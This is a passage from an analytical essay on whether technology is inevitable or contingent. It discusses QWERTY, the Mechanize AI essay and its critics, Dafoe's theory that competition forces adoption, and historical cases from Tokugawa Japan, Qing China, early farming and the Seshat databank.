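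Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They pointed out that the Navy study had measured its two groups' starting speeds in different ways, which favoured Dvorak's layout, and that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. They preferred a 1956 experiment for the US General Services Administration, in which typists practised on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. When a comparison group then got extra practice on QWERTY, it improved more than the typists on Dvorak's layout did. Other studies found that Dvorak's layout had a small advantage or none. Liebowitz and Margolis also noted that QWERTY had faced plenty of competition from other typewriters in its early years.

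Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism seriously weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard, but not the claim that the layout is contingent. If several layouts are about equally good, competition gives people little reason to prefer one of them, and an early lead can decide which is adopted. But this kind of contingency hardly helps someone who wants to change the direction of technology. They would need cases in which a much better design lost permanently. Liebowitz and Margolis think these are rare, because someone could usually make money by arranging the switch to the better design.

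### Running the same market several times

Nobody can rerun the history of the typewriter, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) found a way to rerun a small market. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they set up a website where people could listen to and rate 48 songs by unknown bands, and download the ones they liked. More than 14,000 people took part, most of them from a website for teenagers.

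The researchers randomly assigned some of these people to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and had the same songs and the same sort of visitors, so any lasting difference between worlds had to come from chance and from people influencing each other.

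The worlds diverged a good deal. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 songs in the group without download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song in that group's top five had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, the results became even more unequal and less predictable. Quality still mattered somewhat, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

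Arthur's model assumes that early choices affect later ones, whereas this experiment measured the effect on real people. It is limited as evidence about technology, however. Taste in music varies, and nobody lost anything by downloading a bad song. Many technologies improve as more people use them, but the songs did not. The songs also all existed beforehand, so the experiment tested which products succeed, not which ones people invent. The results are probably most relevant to technologies whose quality is hard to judge, because buyers then look at what others have bought. We should expect less divergence when performance is easy to measure, as it was with bicycle tyres on a racing track.

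### Mechanize and the technology tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply the argument from simultaneous invention to AI. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work. They describe technologies as a tree in which each depends on earlier ones, and argue that people discover this tree rather than design it. They think people will end up with much the same technologies whatever they choose, and will develop them "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", and that bans can delay this but not prevent it.

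That claim covers the order in which technologies appear and the form they take, as well as whether they appear at all, and the evidence for it does not support all three equally. The most impressive case is aluminium. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of extracting it, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. But Barnett and colleagues picked this case because it was striking, and in Potter's larger sample two efforts could count as the same invention without matching so closely.

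The essay also compares the Aztecs with the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for more than ten thousand years. Both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, the concept of zero and officials who collected taxes. Unlike Darwin and Wallace, the two societies had no reading in common, so this is the essay's best evidence that people will arrive at many basic technologies from very different starting points. It is poor evidence about timing, because writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. The list of similarities is also selective, since only the Spanish had iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships.

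In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya even built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is not convinced, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on their backs. Whatever the explanation, people in Mesoamerica had the wheel without its most important use. An invention can be likely to appear in many histories even if its uses vary.

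Drago also mentions inventions that people lost. Greeks in the second century BC built a mechanical device for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century. Builders went even longer without knowing how to make Roman concrete. These losses are a serious problem for a theory that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim that inventions arrive eventually, since people did build complex machines again and have largely worked out how the Romans made their concrete.

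The essay's analogy with biology supports a similar conclusion. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, which suggests there are few good ways to build such an eye. But the nerve fibres in a vertebrate eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while an octopus has no blind spot. Both animals see well enough, and natural selection has not removed the difference. Drago adds that many species never converge, and that spiders do well with eight eyes.

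Barnett and colleagues rely on one case for the timing of AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA that enough computing power to train GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. That short gap does not show that the computing power had to be available by 2020. Drago points to other decisions that affected the date. Google published its research on the transformer, the type of neural network GPT-4 uses, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit and they could expect no return. He thinks decisions like these have brought general AI decades closer, but "decades" is a guess, because he does not estimate how long someone else would have taken to do the same things. Even if he is right, he has shown only that these decisions affect when general AI arrives, not whether it does.

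Drago's argument is stronger on the order of inventions. People need lenses before they can make telescopes, but many technologies do not depend on each other in this way. In principle, people could develop better defences for computer systems before better attacks. His main historical example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years when it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and solar power became much cheaper as companies made more of it. These supporters were deliberately using the increasing returns in Arthur's model. Solar power might have become cheap eventually without them, but it would probably have taken longer. Like Barnett and colleagues, Drago has an interest in his own conclusion, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI to act for individual users.

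Barnett and colleagues claim only that people cannot prevent technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, and they use this condition to explain away cloning and nuclear power. Drago replies that the thesis has become unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people did not develop must not have been useful enough. The complaint is fair as the essay stands, but Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying in advance how large an advantage must be to count and how long people would have to refrain from developing such a technology for the thesis to be false.

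Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but thinks Barnett and colleagues draw the wrong lesson from it. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. Keller replies that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers well above sea level, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Keller also believes Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and left hundreds of thousands dead. Even if the end point is fixed, people may have good reason to care how they get there.

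Clancy's *Are technologies inevitable* takes a position between Drago's and Mechanize's. He argues that existing technologies can combine in a vast number of ways, that people have explored few of these, and that some inventions then gain a lead by accident. He therefore expects policy to have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technology. But the useful combinations may be a small part of the whole, and human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. So he suspects that the major kinds of technology would eventually appear in most histories. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that the order and manner of invention are fixed, although nobody can check what would happen over many centuries.

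Barnett and colleagues mainly want to show that AI will replace human workers instead of assisting them. Their cases of simultaneous invention are not evidence about which kind of AI will prevail, because people could discover how to build both. They argue instead that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect companies and countries that automate fully to outcompete those that do not. This argument depends on what rivals have to adopt once a technology exists, so someone could accept it and still think that most inventions were accidents.

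## How competition pushes rivals to adopt a technology

People can ignore a new technology, but often not for long. Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism attributes this to military and economic competition, which it says confines societies to a narrow range of technologies and institutions.

The process begins when one group uses a newly available technology to gain an advantage. Its rivals then lose resources or security, and have to copy the group, become part of it or decline. Suppose three companies carry grain in sailing ships, and one of them buys steamships that make twice as many voyages a year. It can now cut its prices and still make a profit, so the other two lose customers. They can buy their own steamships, sell out to the first company, or shrink until they serve only the routes where steam has no advantage, such as those with nowhere to take on coal.

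All three owners might have preferred to stay with sail. But one user is enough to start the process, so preventing it requires everyone who could use the technology to hold back. The process can still fail at any step. The technology may give no real advantage, or the supposed rivals may not want the same customers or land. A country that grows rich from a new technology may even enrich its neighbours by trading with them. Military strength, however, matters only in comparison with a possible enemy's. Since wealth can buy weapons, a purely economic advantage can also become a threat.

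### Levels of selection

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes several levels at which ways of living succeed or fail. Individual psychology and local circumstances are at the bottom, followed by culture. Military and economic competition comes next and affects whether a community can keep its land, capital and people. In his doctoral thesis he put the environment at the top, since a civilisation that beats all its rivals may still ruin the surroundings it depends on.

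Dafoe gives the example of a new kind of art. Anyone can invent one, but it will appear everywhere only if its artists have money and other groups don't oppose it too strongly. Higher levels limit lower ones because people can keep up a way of living only while they have the resources for it. For example, a community devoted to an expensive custom may still lose the land that pays for it.

Competition at higher levels rules out some options but leaves open which of the rest a society adopts. If a society would accept ten ways of organising its railways and competition rules out seven, its culture and politics still determine which of the other three it uses. Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of a more general one that also allows for constructivism. On this view, the two sides disagree mainly about how many options competition leaves, which could vary a lot from case to case.

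A higher level isn't necessarily quicker or stronger at a given moment. An army can conquer a country in weeks, while exhausted soil may take centuries to make one collapse. Lower levels can also influence higher ones, as when governments agree on rules about trade or war that change what it takes to win. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined greatly and that a more global culture may have changed how the higher levels work. His ordering is therefore most plausible over long periods.

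### Elimination and anticipation

Competition can change what people do by eliminating those who fall behind, or by making people change course because they expect to be eliminated. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) shows how elimination can work even if nobody understands it. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight that none had. In the same way, companies that happen to use profitable methods survive while others run out of money. An economist can then predict which methods will become common without knowing what any manager was thinking.

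Alchian's argument also implies that elimination has limits. A company needs only some profit to survive, not the largest profit possible, so many methods can survive when competition is weak. The surviving methods are also only the best of those somebody has tried.

Kenneth Waltz applied a similar idea to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states must copy more successful rivals or fall behind, which makes their armies more alike. For example, many countries set up general staffs on the Prussian model after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Waltz also described socialisation, in which states take on each other's norms through regular dealings. The Bolsheviks, for instance, first rejected ordinary diplomacy but soon practised it.

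Waltz acknowledged that states die much less often than firms do, so elimination explains less of their behavior and the explanation must rely mostly on imitation. Only a few great powers also exist at any time. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out among thousands of companies, but a single victorious state may owe its success to geography or a lucky battle, and its rivals may copy something that did not help it win.

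Dafoe calls the anticipation of elimination "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers can test a wing in a wind tunnel and discard the design if it performs badly, without having to build an aeroplane and watch it crash. Governments and companies similarly imagine what will happen if they fall behind, and try to change before it does.

Anticipation allows competition to influence people who never fight a war or face bankruptcy, but it also makes Dafoe's theory harder to test. Suppose ministers enlarge their country's navy, saying that it would lose its trade if it were weaker. They may be right, they may have exaggerated the danger, or they may admire military greatness and be using the danger as an excuse. The navy grows in each case, so we can't tell from its growth which explanation is correct. Dafoe concedes that one could equally attribute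 such behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. He adds that communities imitate those they look up to, who are often rich or powerful, so they may copy the same things without any fear of losing.

A government that adopts every weapon it is afraid to be without never finds out what would have happened otherwise, whereas engineers can check wind tunnel results against aeroplanes that fly. Cases where the danger changed are more informative. If governments are responding to a real threat, exposed countries should copy their rivals' weapons sooner than sheltered ones, and all of them should make less effort when the threat recedes. If ideology explains their behaviour, they should keep adopting weapons regardless of the threat. This test is imperfect, because an arms industry that grew up in response to a threat may have enough political influence to outlast it.

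If rivals are mistaken about the danger, better information might be enough to relieve the pressure and stop them. But a country that stops worrying about a real danger may be the next to lose.

### How long displacement takes

A simple model from biology gives a rough idea of how fast a practice can spread through elimination alone. Let x be the share of all resources held by the people who use the practice, and suppose that their resources grow faster than everyone else's by a constant rate s per year. The share then changes at the rate

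dx/dt = s·x(1−x)

The users' share of resources, x, grows slowly at first because there are few users, and slowly at the end because there are few others left to displace. The ratio of users' resources to everyone else's, x/(1−x), grows exponentially at rate s. For the share to rise from 1% to 99%, this ratio must grow from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes ln(9,801)/s, or about 9.2/s years.

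| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 10% | 46 | 92 |

An advantage of 1% a year is large for a whole society, because it multiplies relative wealth by about 2.7 every century. Even so, a practice with that advantage that starts with 1% of resources would take about 920 years to displace the alternatives. Starting with 0.01% would increase that to only about 1,380 years.

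Assadi suggests that rapid technological change shields societies from selection, and the formula helps show how strong this effect might be. Suppose a practice starts at a share of 1% and has an advantage of 1% a year, but a new technology removes the advantage after fifty years. The practice will have reached a share of only about 1.6%. If technology had stayed the same for a thousand years, its share would have risen above 99%. Selection could also become stronger if economic growth stopped. Assadi points out that incomes are far above subsistence today, and that people would have less to spare for costly practices if population caught up with economic output.

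Rapid change gives much less protection against large advantages. With an advantage of 10% a year, the same practice would reach about 60% in fifty years. Rapid change also gives little protection against a habit that is an advantage at every level of technology, such as reinvesting more of one's income.

The model leaves out copying and conquest, either of which can spread a practice much faster. It also assumes that the advantage stays constant, although early users often gain most while few others have the technology. A country can also lose share and still grow richer. Suppose two countries start with equal wealth, and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 3%. After two hundred years, the slower country has only about 12% of their combined wealth, but it is more than 50 times richer than it was at the start. Its people may be content with this, unless the other country can use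 its extra wealth to take what they have.

### Exposure and the cost of copying

How much a community loses by going without a technology depends on its exposure to rivals, the size of the advantage, and the time available. The sea helped Tokugawa Japan do without firearms for about two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Britain really plans its cities or housing with invasion in mind, given that it has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe replied that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still have a lot of influence in domestic politics. This is good evidence that people anticipate competition, but it does not show whether Britain would suffer much if they ignored the warnings.

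Rivals may also want a technology but be unable to copy it. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, compared how Britain and Russia adopted submarines and electricity before and during the First World War. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. But it was far behind Britain in military use of electricity, even though its military had sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers.

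Submarines needed a fairly small group of skilled people, whereas electrification needed engineers and factories throughout the economy. Russia bought parts such as high-voltage transformers abroad, and its industry could not make them when the war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army had so little signalling equipment and skill in encryption that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners.

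The submarine comparison makes it less likely that Russia's problem was a general dislike of new technology. The comparison involves only two countries, though, and Russia had many other weaknesses. If Ding and Dafoe are right, competition does not always make rivals more alike. When a technology depends on a whole industrial economy, the leader may keep its advantage for decades, and rivals that can't copy the technology may decline however much they want to adopt it.

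Organisations can also be slow to adopt a technology that is available to them. Ding and Dafoe report that the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Navies may change their habits little in peacetime, even for an advantage that would matter in a war.

### Local electricity supply in Britain

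Britain's local power stations, which Dafoe cites from Thomas Hughes's work, show how long a costly arrangement can last. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that London had many small power stations when Berlin and Chicago had a few large ones. Hughes attributed the difference partly to how each city divided authority among its local governments. He thought London's arrangement held back its industry, while Chicago's industrial output grew rapidly. In *Networks of Power*, he subtitled his chapter on London "The Primacy of Politics" and the one on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology".

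These stations suited the British preference for local democracy, and the law protected them. According to Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, the law before 1914 largely prevented electricity companies from expanding their areas or connecting with their neighbours. An efficient company therefore could not simply take over a less efficient one's customers. This hurt Britain indirectly by making power more expensive for factories that had to compete with foreign ones. Politics was only part of the reason supply stayed small-scale. Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, blame Britain's slow electrification mainly on the collapse of its leading electrical company in 1882, which left the surviving firms short of money and able to take on only small projects.

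The First World War made the arrangement much more costly. Munitions factories needed more power just as coal was becoming scarce, because about 250,000 miners joined the armed forces in the first year. According to Coleman, the generating capacity suppliers had installed or ordered doubled, from about 1.1 million kilowatts in 1914 to 2.2 million in 1918. By the end of the war, almost 95% of munitions factories took their electricity from central power stations. Engineers in Lancashire and Cheshire calculated that connecting their local systems would save coal and about £82,000.

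Some savings were possible without new power stations. Western Power Distribution's *World War One and the electricity network* credits government intervention with raising Birmingham's load factor from 25% to 40%. Load factor is average output as a share of peak output, so if the peak stayed the same, this rise would mean 60% more electricity.

Even so, local supply outlasted the crisis. Wartime committees recommended a central authority, and in 1919 the government appointed Electricity Commissioners to coordinate production by region. But they had no compulsory powers, as the Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* notes. *Wonders of World Engineering* quotes them complaining that poor coordination wasted capital and coal and made electricity more expensive. In 1926 Parliament passed an act that led to the National Grid. The new Central Electricity Board began work in 1927, concentrating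 generation in a few efficient stations and linking them with high-voltage lines. The grid was already operating by the Second World War, though Dafoe dates the change to that war in the interview.

Coleman disputes Hughes's emphasis on efficiency. He argues that governments mainly wanted a secure supply that could withstand air attack, strikes, sabotage and accidents, and would accept a less efficient system to get it. If he is right, fear of the next war did more than economic competition to end local supply. Britain would then have changed its system in anticipation, since it had just won a war with the old one, though only after the government took a large part in running that system.

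Denmark reached a different workable outcome from Britain's. Coleman cites the geographer Steve Hinchliffe's account of how local Danish utilities merged from the bottom up and the system kept much of its mixed, local character. Danish manufacturers had foreign competitors too. Competition may have made isolated power stations too expensive in both countries, but it seems to have left each country some choice about who would run the larger systems that replaced them.

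## How the claim has been tested against history

Britain and Denmark both had foreign competitors, so comparing them reveals little about the effects of competition. A better test would compare societies that differ in how exposed they are to rivals. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that the structure of the international system affects how much states compete, and therefore how willing their leaders are to speed up adoption of new technology. They focus on adoption because states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad.

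A test also needs an outcome fixed in advance, such as the adoption of a particular technology within fifty years. It would then count against the theory if exposed societies often kept their land and independence without the technology, or if sheltered societies adopted it as quickly as exposed ones. The historical evidence doesn't meet this standard, but some of it is still informative.

### Guns in Japan

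Historians disagree about whether guns made European governments stronger, by forcing them to raise and supply larger armies, or whether stronger governments came first and then made good use of guns. Guns and governments developed together over centuries, so European evidence alone can't easily settle the question. Morillo's *Guns and Government* (1995) therefore examined Japan, where well-developed guns arrived in 1543. Rival lords had been building their own domains and fighting each other for survival since about 1477. If guns drove the change, stronger regional government and massed infantry should have appeared well after 1543. Morillo concluded that both were developing before 1543, and that strong government was the main cause.

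The date is less precise than it looks, because Galindo García (2026) reports in *Tools and regalia* that Japanese armies used simpler handguns as early as the 1520s. Even that was decades after the lords began building their domains, so it does little to support the theory that guns started the process. Morillo's result counts against the idea that a weapon by itself reshapes institutions, but it fits Dafoe's theory fairly well, because rulers in Europe and Japan competed for survival and both regions developed large infantry armies under stronger governments. However, Morillo chose Japan partly because it resembled Europe in other ways, such as its growing economy and military elite, and these may also have contributed.

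Most societies anticipate military pressure, which makes its effects hard to see, so Dafoe looked for one that had gone against what competition seemed to require. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603, gathered Japan's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to open Japan to trade, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop firing. He promised to return with more ships.

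Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which replaced the shogunate with a government under the emperor. The new leaders sent people to the West to learn its industrial methods. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice could last only as long as Western powers left it alone.

Historians reject an important part of this story. The belief that Japan gave up guns owes much to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued that the Japanese stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that Japanese historians have found records of guns all over the country. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000, while its warriors had only 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the following year.

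Villagers mostly used guns to hunt and protect crops. According to Enomoto, lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. Villages also decided who could use a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because the villagers thought he was selfish.

The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, and Galindo García confirms that they paid some gunsmiths whether or not they made anything. But he cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period. Guns largely stopped improving, however. The Japanese knew from 1643 about flintlocks, which did not need a burning cord to fire. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained only gifts and objects of study.

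The corrected history is still useful for testing Dafoe's theory, because Japan's exposure to competition changed twice. While the lords were at war, guns spread so quickly that gunners made up about 30% of the forces that invaded Korea in the 1590s. Under the Tokugawa peace, weapons hardly improved for two centuries. When a foreign threat appeared, Japan modernised quickly. We would expect this pattern if competition drives adoption. But the shoguns, who feared their former enemies, also contributed to the stagnation by deliberately making it hard for them to arm.

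Perry's arrival was also less surprising than Dafoe's account suggests. Galindo García mentions a Japanese writer who argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only with foreign weapons, and another who criticised Edo's coastal defences in 1842. The shogunate did little in response, because it could not easily let the domains rearm without endangering itself. People can therefore see a threat coming and fail to act on it because they are more afraid of rivals at home.

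Japan did not respond as a single actor, either. *The New Cambridge History of Japan* chapter *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024) describes how new weapons and military reforms helped bring down the shogunate, in Japan's first large-scale fighting in two centuries. Conscripts then replaced the samurai. The country kept its independence, but its old rulers and warrior class lost their positions even as it adopted the new weapons, so "adopt or be eliminated" poorly describes the choice they faced.

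### Qing China's response to the same threat

One might have expected China to modernise before Japan. It had come under Western pressure earlier, when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and forced it to open several ports. China's Qing dynasty also already had a central bureaucracy, while Japan's domains largely governed themselves.

The Qing government did try to modernize. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) describes the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861–95, in which officials founded arsenals, shipyards, military academies and foreign-language schools. But the reforms mostly concerned weapons and military technology, whereas Japan also introduced compulsory schooling, changed who owned land and built a national railway network. China's first working railway, a 14.5 km line, was dismantled in 1877 amid local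 unrest. Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95 and forced it to give up Taiwan and pay a huge indemnity. In 1901 the Qing court announced reforms like Japan's, and the dynasty fell in 1912.

Koyama and colleagues reject the explanation that the Japanese welcomed reform and the Chinese did not, because many Japanese people resisted it too. Their model instead assumes that places further from the centre are harder to govern and defend. When strong enemies threaten a fairly small state from several directions, its best option is to pool its resources under one government. A very large state has more resources but struggles to coordinate several distant defences from one capital. Giving regional officials more power may help with defence, but it makes national reform harder.

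Qing China covered about 14 million square kilometres and faced Russia by land and other Western powers by sea. In 1858, during a war with Britain and France, it gave Russia about 600,000 square kilometres to avoid fighting on a second front. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first. Japan was smaller and had only the sea to defend, so regional and national interests conflicted less.

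Explanations besides size are plausible. Ma, Rubin and Yin, in *On the Origins of Modern East Asia*, emphasise how the two countries acquired knowledge and how centralised their politics were. Ma and Rubin (2024), in *Ideology and economic change*, argue that China's official ideology could not account for a defeat by Japan, so the defeat allowed China to borrow Japan's reforms. With only two countries and several differences between them, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

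Comparing Japan with China raises a problem for the claim that competition compels adoption. About 15 years passed between Perry's arrival and the Meiji Restoration, but 59 years passed between the end of the First Opium War and the Qing reforms of 1901. If the theory predicts broad modernisation within thirty years of a serious threat, it holds for Japan but not for China. If it predicts that a state will either modernise or lose territory and power, it holds for both, but then it is hard to imagine a result that would refute it. China's losses are good evidence that delay was harmful, but they also show that even very large losses can fail to produce the response that would avoid them.

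Koyama and colleagues' model poses a further problem for Dafoe's theory. In the model, the same threat pushes a small state towards central government and a large one away from it. The theory could account for this if it made the range of workable institutions depend on a state's size and position. Competition might then still narrow each state's options without making states more alike.

China and Japan also influenced each other, so they are not independent tests of the claim. In 1845, one Japanese scholar wanted to open the country to trade temporarily so that it could modernise and avoid China's fate, and China later copied Japan. Japan may therefore have responded quickly partly because China was attacked first.

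### The spread of farming

The history of farming tests the claim over a much longer period. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. For his argument to hold, farming must have made people worse off and must have spread because farmers outcompeted foragers. The evidence for both is fairly good, with some important exceptions.

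Much of the evidence on health comes from skeletons. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, George Armelagos and his colleagues compared people who lived before and after the local population began to farm maize intensively. The farmers had almost 50% more of the tooth defects that indicate malnutrition, and about three times as many bone lesions from infectious disease. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) combined measurements of 167 prehistoric European skeletons with DNA to estimate how tall each person might have grown. They found that early farmers were about four centimetres shorter than their genes would predict, compared with earlier foragers.

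Skeletons can be misleading, however, because a disease that kills quickly leaves no mark on the bones, as James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). A skeleton without lesions may therefore belong to someone who died soon after falling ill. Lesions may show that a person was strong enough to live with an illness for years, so more of them could mean better survival. This objection is less serious for height, but the skeletons archaeologists find may still not be typical of the people who were alive at the time.

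In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), Samuel Bowles estimated how much food each hour of work produced, including time spent on storage and processing. He found no sign that the first farmers did better than foragers. He suggested that farming may have spread because it supported faster population growth and gave communities more military strength. This supports Assadi's explanation, although Bowles relied partly on records of much more recent foragers and farmers.

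Ancient DNA helps to show whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers took up farming. In *Genomic insights into the origin of farming in the ancient Near East* (2016), Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues found that the early farmers of the southern Levant and of the Zagros mountains in Iran were genetically very different from each other, and that each group descended largely from local foragers. Some foragers in the region must therefore have learned farming from their neighbours or developed it themselves.

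In much of Europe, by contrast, farming arrived with migrants whose ancestors came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. Dates for early farming sites suggest that it advanced by about one kilometre a year on average. It reached Britain around 4000 BC. The newcomers there almost entirely replaced the local foragers and mixed with them very little, according to Selina Brace and colleagues in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (2019).

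DNA is poor evidence of how much force farmers used, even where they almost entirely replaced foragers, because differences in population growth alone could produce much of what geneticists see. Suppose 100 farmers arrive in a region with 1,000 foragers. The number of foragers stays the same, while the number of farmers grows by 1% a year. After 500 years there are about 14,500 farmers, and if the two groups then mix freely, their descendants will have about 94% farmer ancestry. Whether farmers used force may not matter for Assadi's purposes, since foragers would lose ground either way.

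David Graeber and David Wengrow challenge the idea of an agricultural revolution in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that people in the Middle East grew crops for about 3,000 years before they came to depend on them, much longer than domesticating wheat required. Many communities farmed a little and foraged for the rest of their food, and some gave up crops after trying them. In Britain, people seem to have largely abandoned cereals from about 3300 BC and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, although they still kept animals. Many peoples in California had contact with farmers but preferred to keep foraging. Graeber and Wengrow take such cases to show that people deliberately chose how to live.

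In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), the historian Walter Scheidel accepts that people experimented for a long time, but he thinks Graeber and Wengrow give too little weight to material conditions and have trouble explaining why farming and states still came to dominate most of the world. Long delays are compatible with selection. If farming communities grew just 0.3% a year faster than others, their share of the population would take about 3,000 years to rise from 1% to 99%. Random setbacks and local reversals would be common with such a small advantage.

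Graeber and Wengrow's evidence is better at refuting the idea that people had to adopt farming as soon as someone invented it. Britain's farmers managed without much grain for over a thousand years, apparently because no neighbour could exploit this. People in California kept foraging until European colonists arrived, long after farming began elsewhere.

Assadi's inference mostly holds despite the challenge, because many communities can make deliberate choices without anyone choosing the combined result. But he goes further in saying that most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life. What we know about early farmers' health, such as their height, is some evidence for this, but people care about other things too. Some may have wanted to stay in one place, store food or have more children. We don't know whether they would have gone back to foraging.

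### A statistical test on past societies

Case studies make it easy to choose convenient examples. Turchin, Whitehouse, Gavrilets and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this problem in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* by using Seshat, a databank on features of past societies such as population, laws and weapons. It covers several hundred societies from more than thirty regions of the world, some of them followed for thousands of years.

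The researchers wanted to explain three outcomes: a society's scale, including its population and territory; the number of levels in its hierarchy; and how specialised its government was, for example whether it had full-time officials. They tested 17 possible causes from competing theories, including agriculture, military technology, religion and the provision of public goods. Each cause could be in or out of the model, which gave 2^17, or 131,072, combinations.

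They used a dynamic regression, which tries to predict a society's state a century later from its state now. In simplified form:

Y(t+1) = a + b·Y(t) + g₁·X₁(t) + … + g₁₇·X₁₇(t) + N(t) + error

Y is an outcome such as scale, and each X is a possible cause. N allows for the influence of nearby societies and those with related languages, because neighbours copy each other and related peoples inherit similar institutions. If large societies merely tended to have cavalry, the Y(t) term would account for much of the correlation. A positive g for cavalry means that societies with cavalry tended to be larger a century later than their initial size would suggest.

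The main factors in the best model were agricultural productivity and military technology, especially the spread of iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Turchin and colleagues interpret military technology as a sign of how intense warfare between societies was. On their account, agriculture made larger societies possible, and war favoured those that could organise more people. This is what military-economic adaptationism would predict, and the researchers tested it fairly against several rival theories.

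Military technology is an imperfect measure of competition, though. A society might have advanced weapons because it is constantly at war, is rich, or has a trading partner that sells them. *Rise of the war machines* (2021), a related paper by Turchin and colleagues, examined what drove military technology itself. It found that world population, connections between regions and earlier inventions such as iron-working were important, while the size and government of an individual society mattered surprisingly little. That fits the view that weapons appear whatever a particular society does. It also suggests that having them reflects a society's connections to other societies as well as the competitive pressure it was under.

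The number of independent cases is also much smaller than the number of records. Cavalry spread across Europe and Asia largely from the steppe, so dozens of societies may have been responding to what was in effect one development. Correcting for distance and language helps, but it cannot make these societies fully independent cases. In the Americas, the Aztecs and the Incas built large states with neither iron weapons nor cavalry, so the technologies that stand out in the model were not necessary for the outcome.

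Critics have raised more basic doubts about the databank. In 2019 a team that included Turchin used it to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that the team had treated missing information about these beliefs as evidence that they were absent. The team had filled in more than half of the values this way, and the conclusion changed when Beheim and colleagues left those values out. *Nature* published their criticism in 2021, and the original team retracted its paper. A group of historians also complained that research assistants had coded complicated evidence without enough help from specialists.

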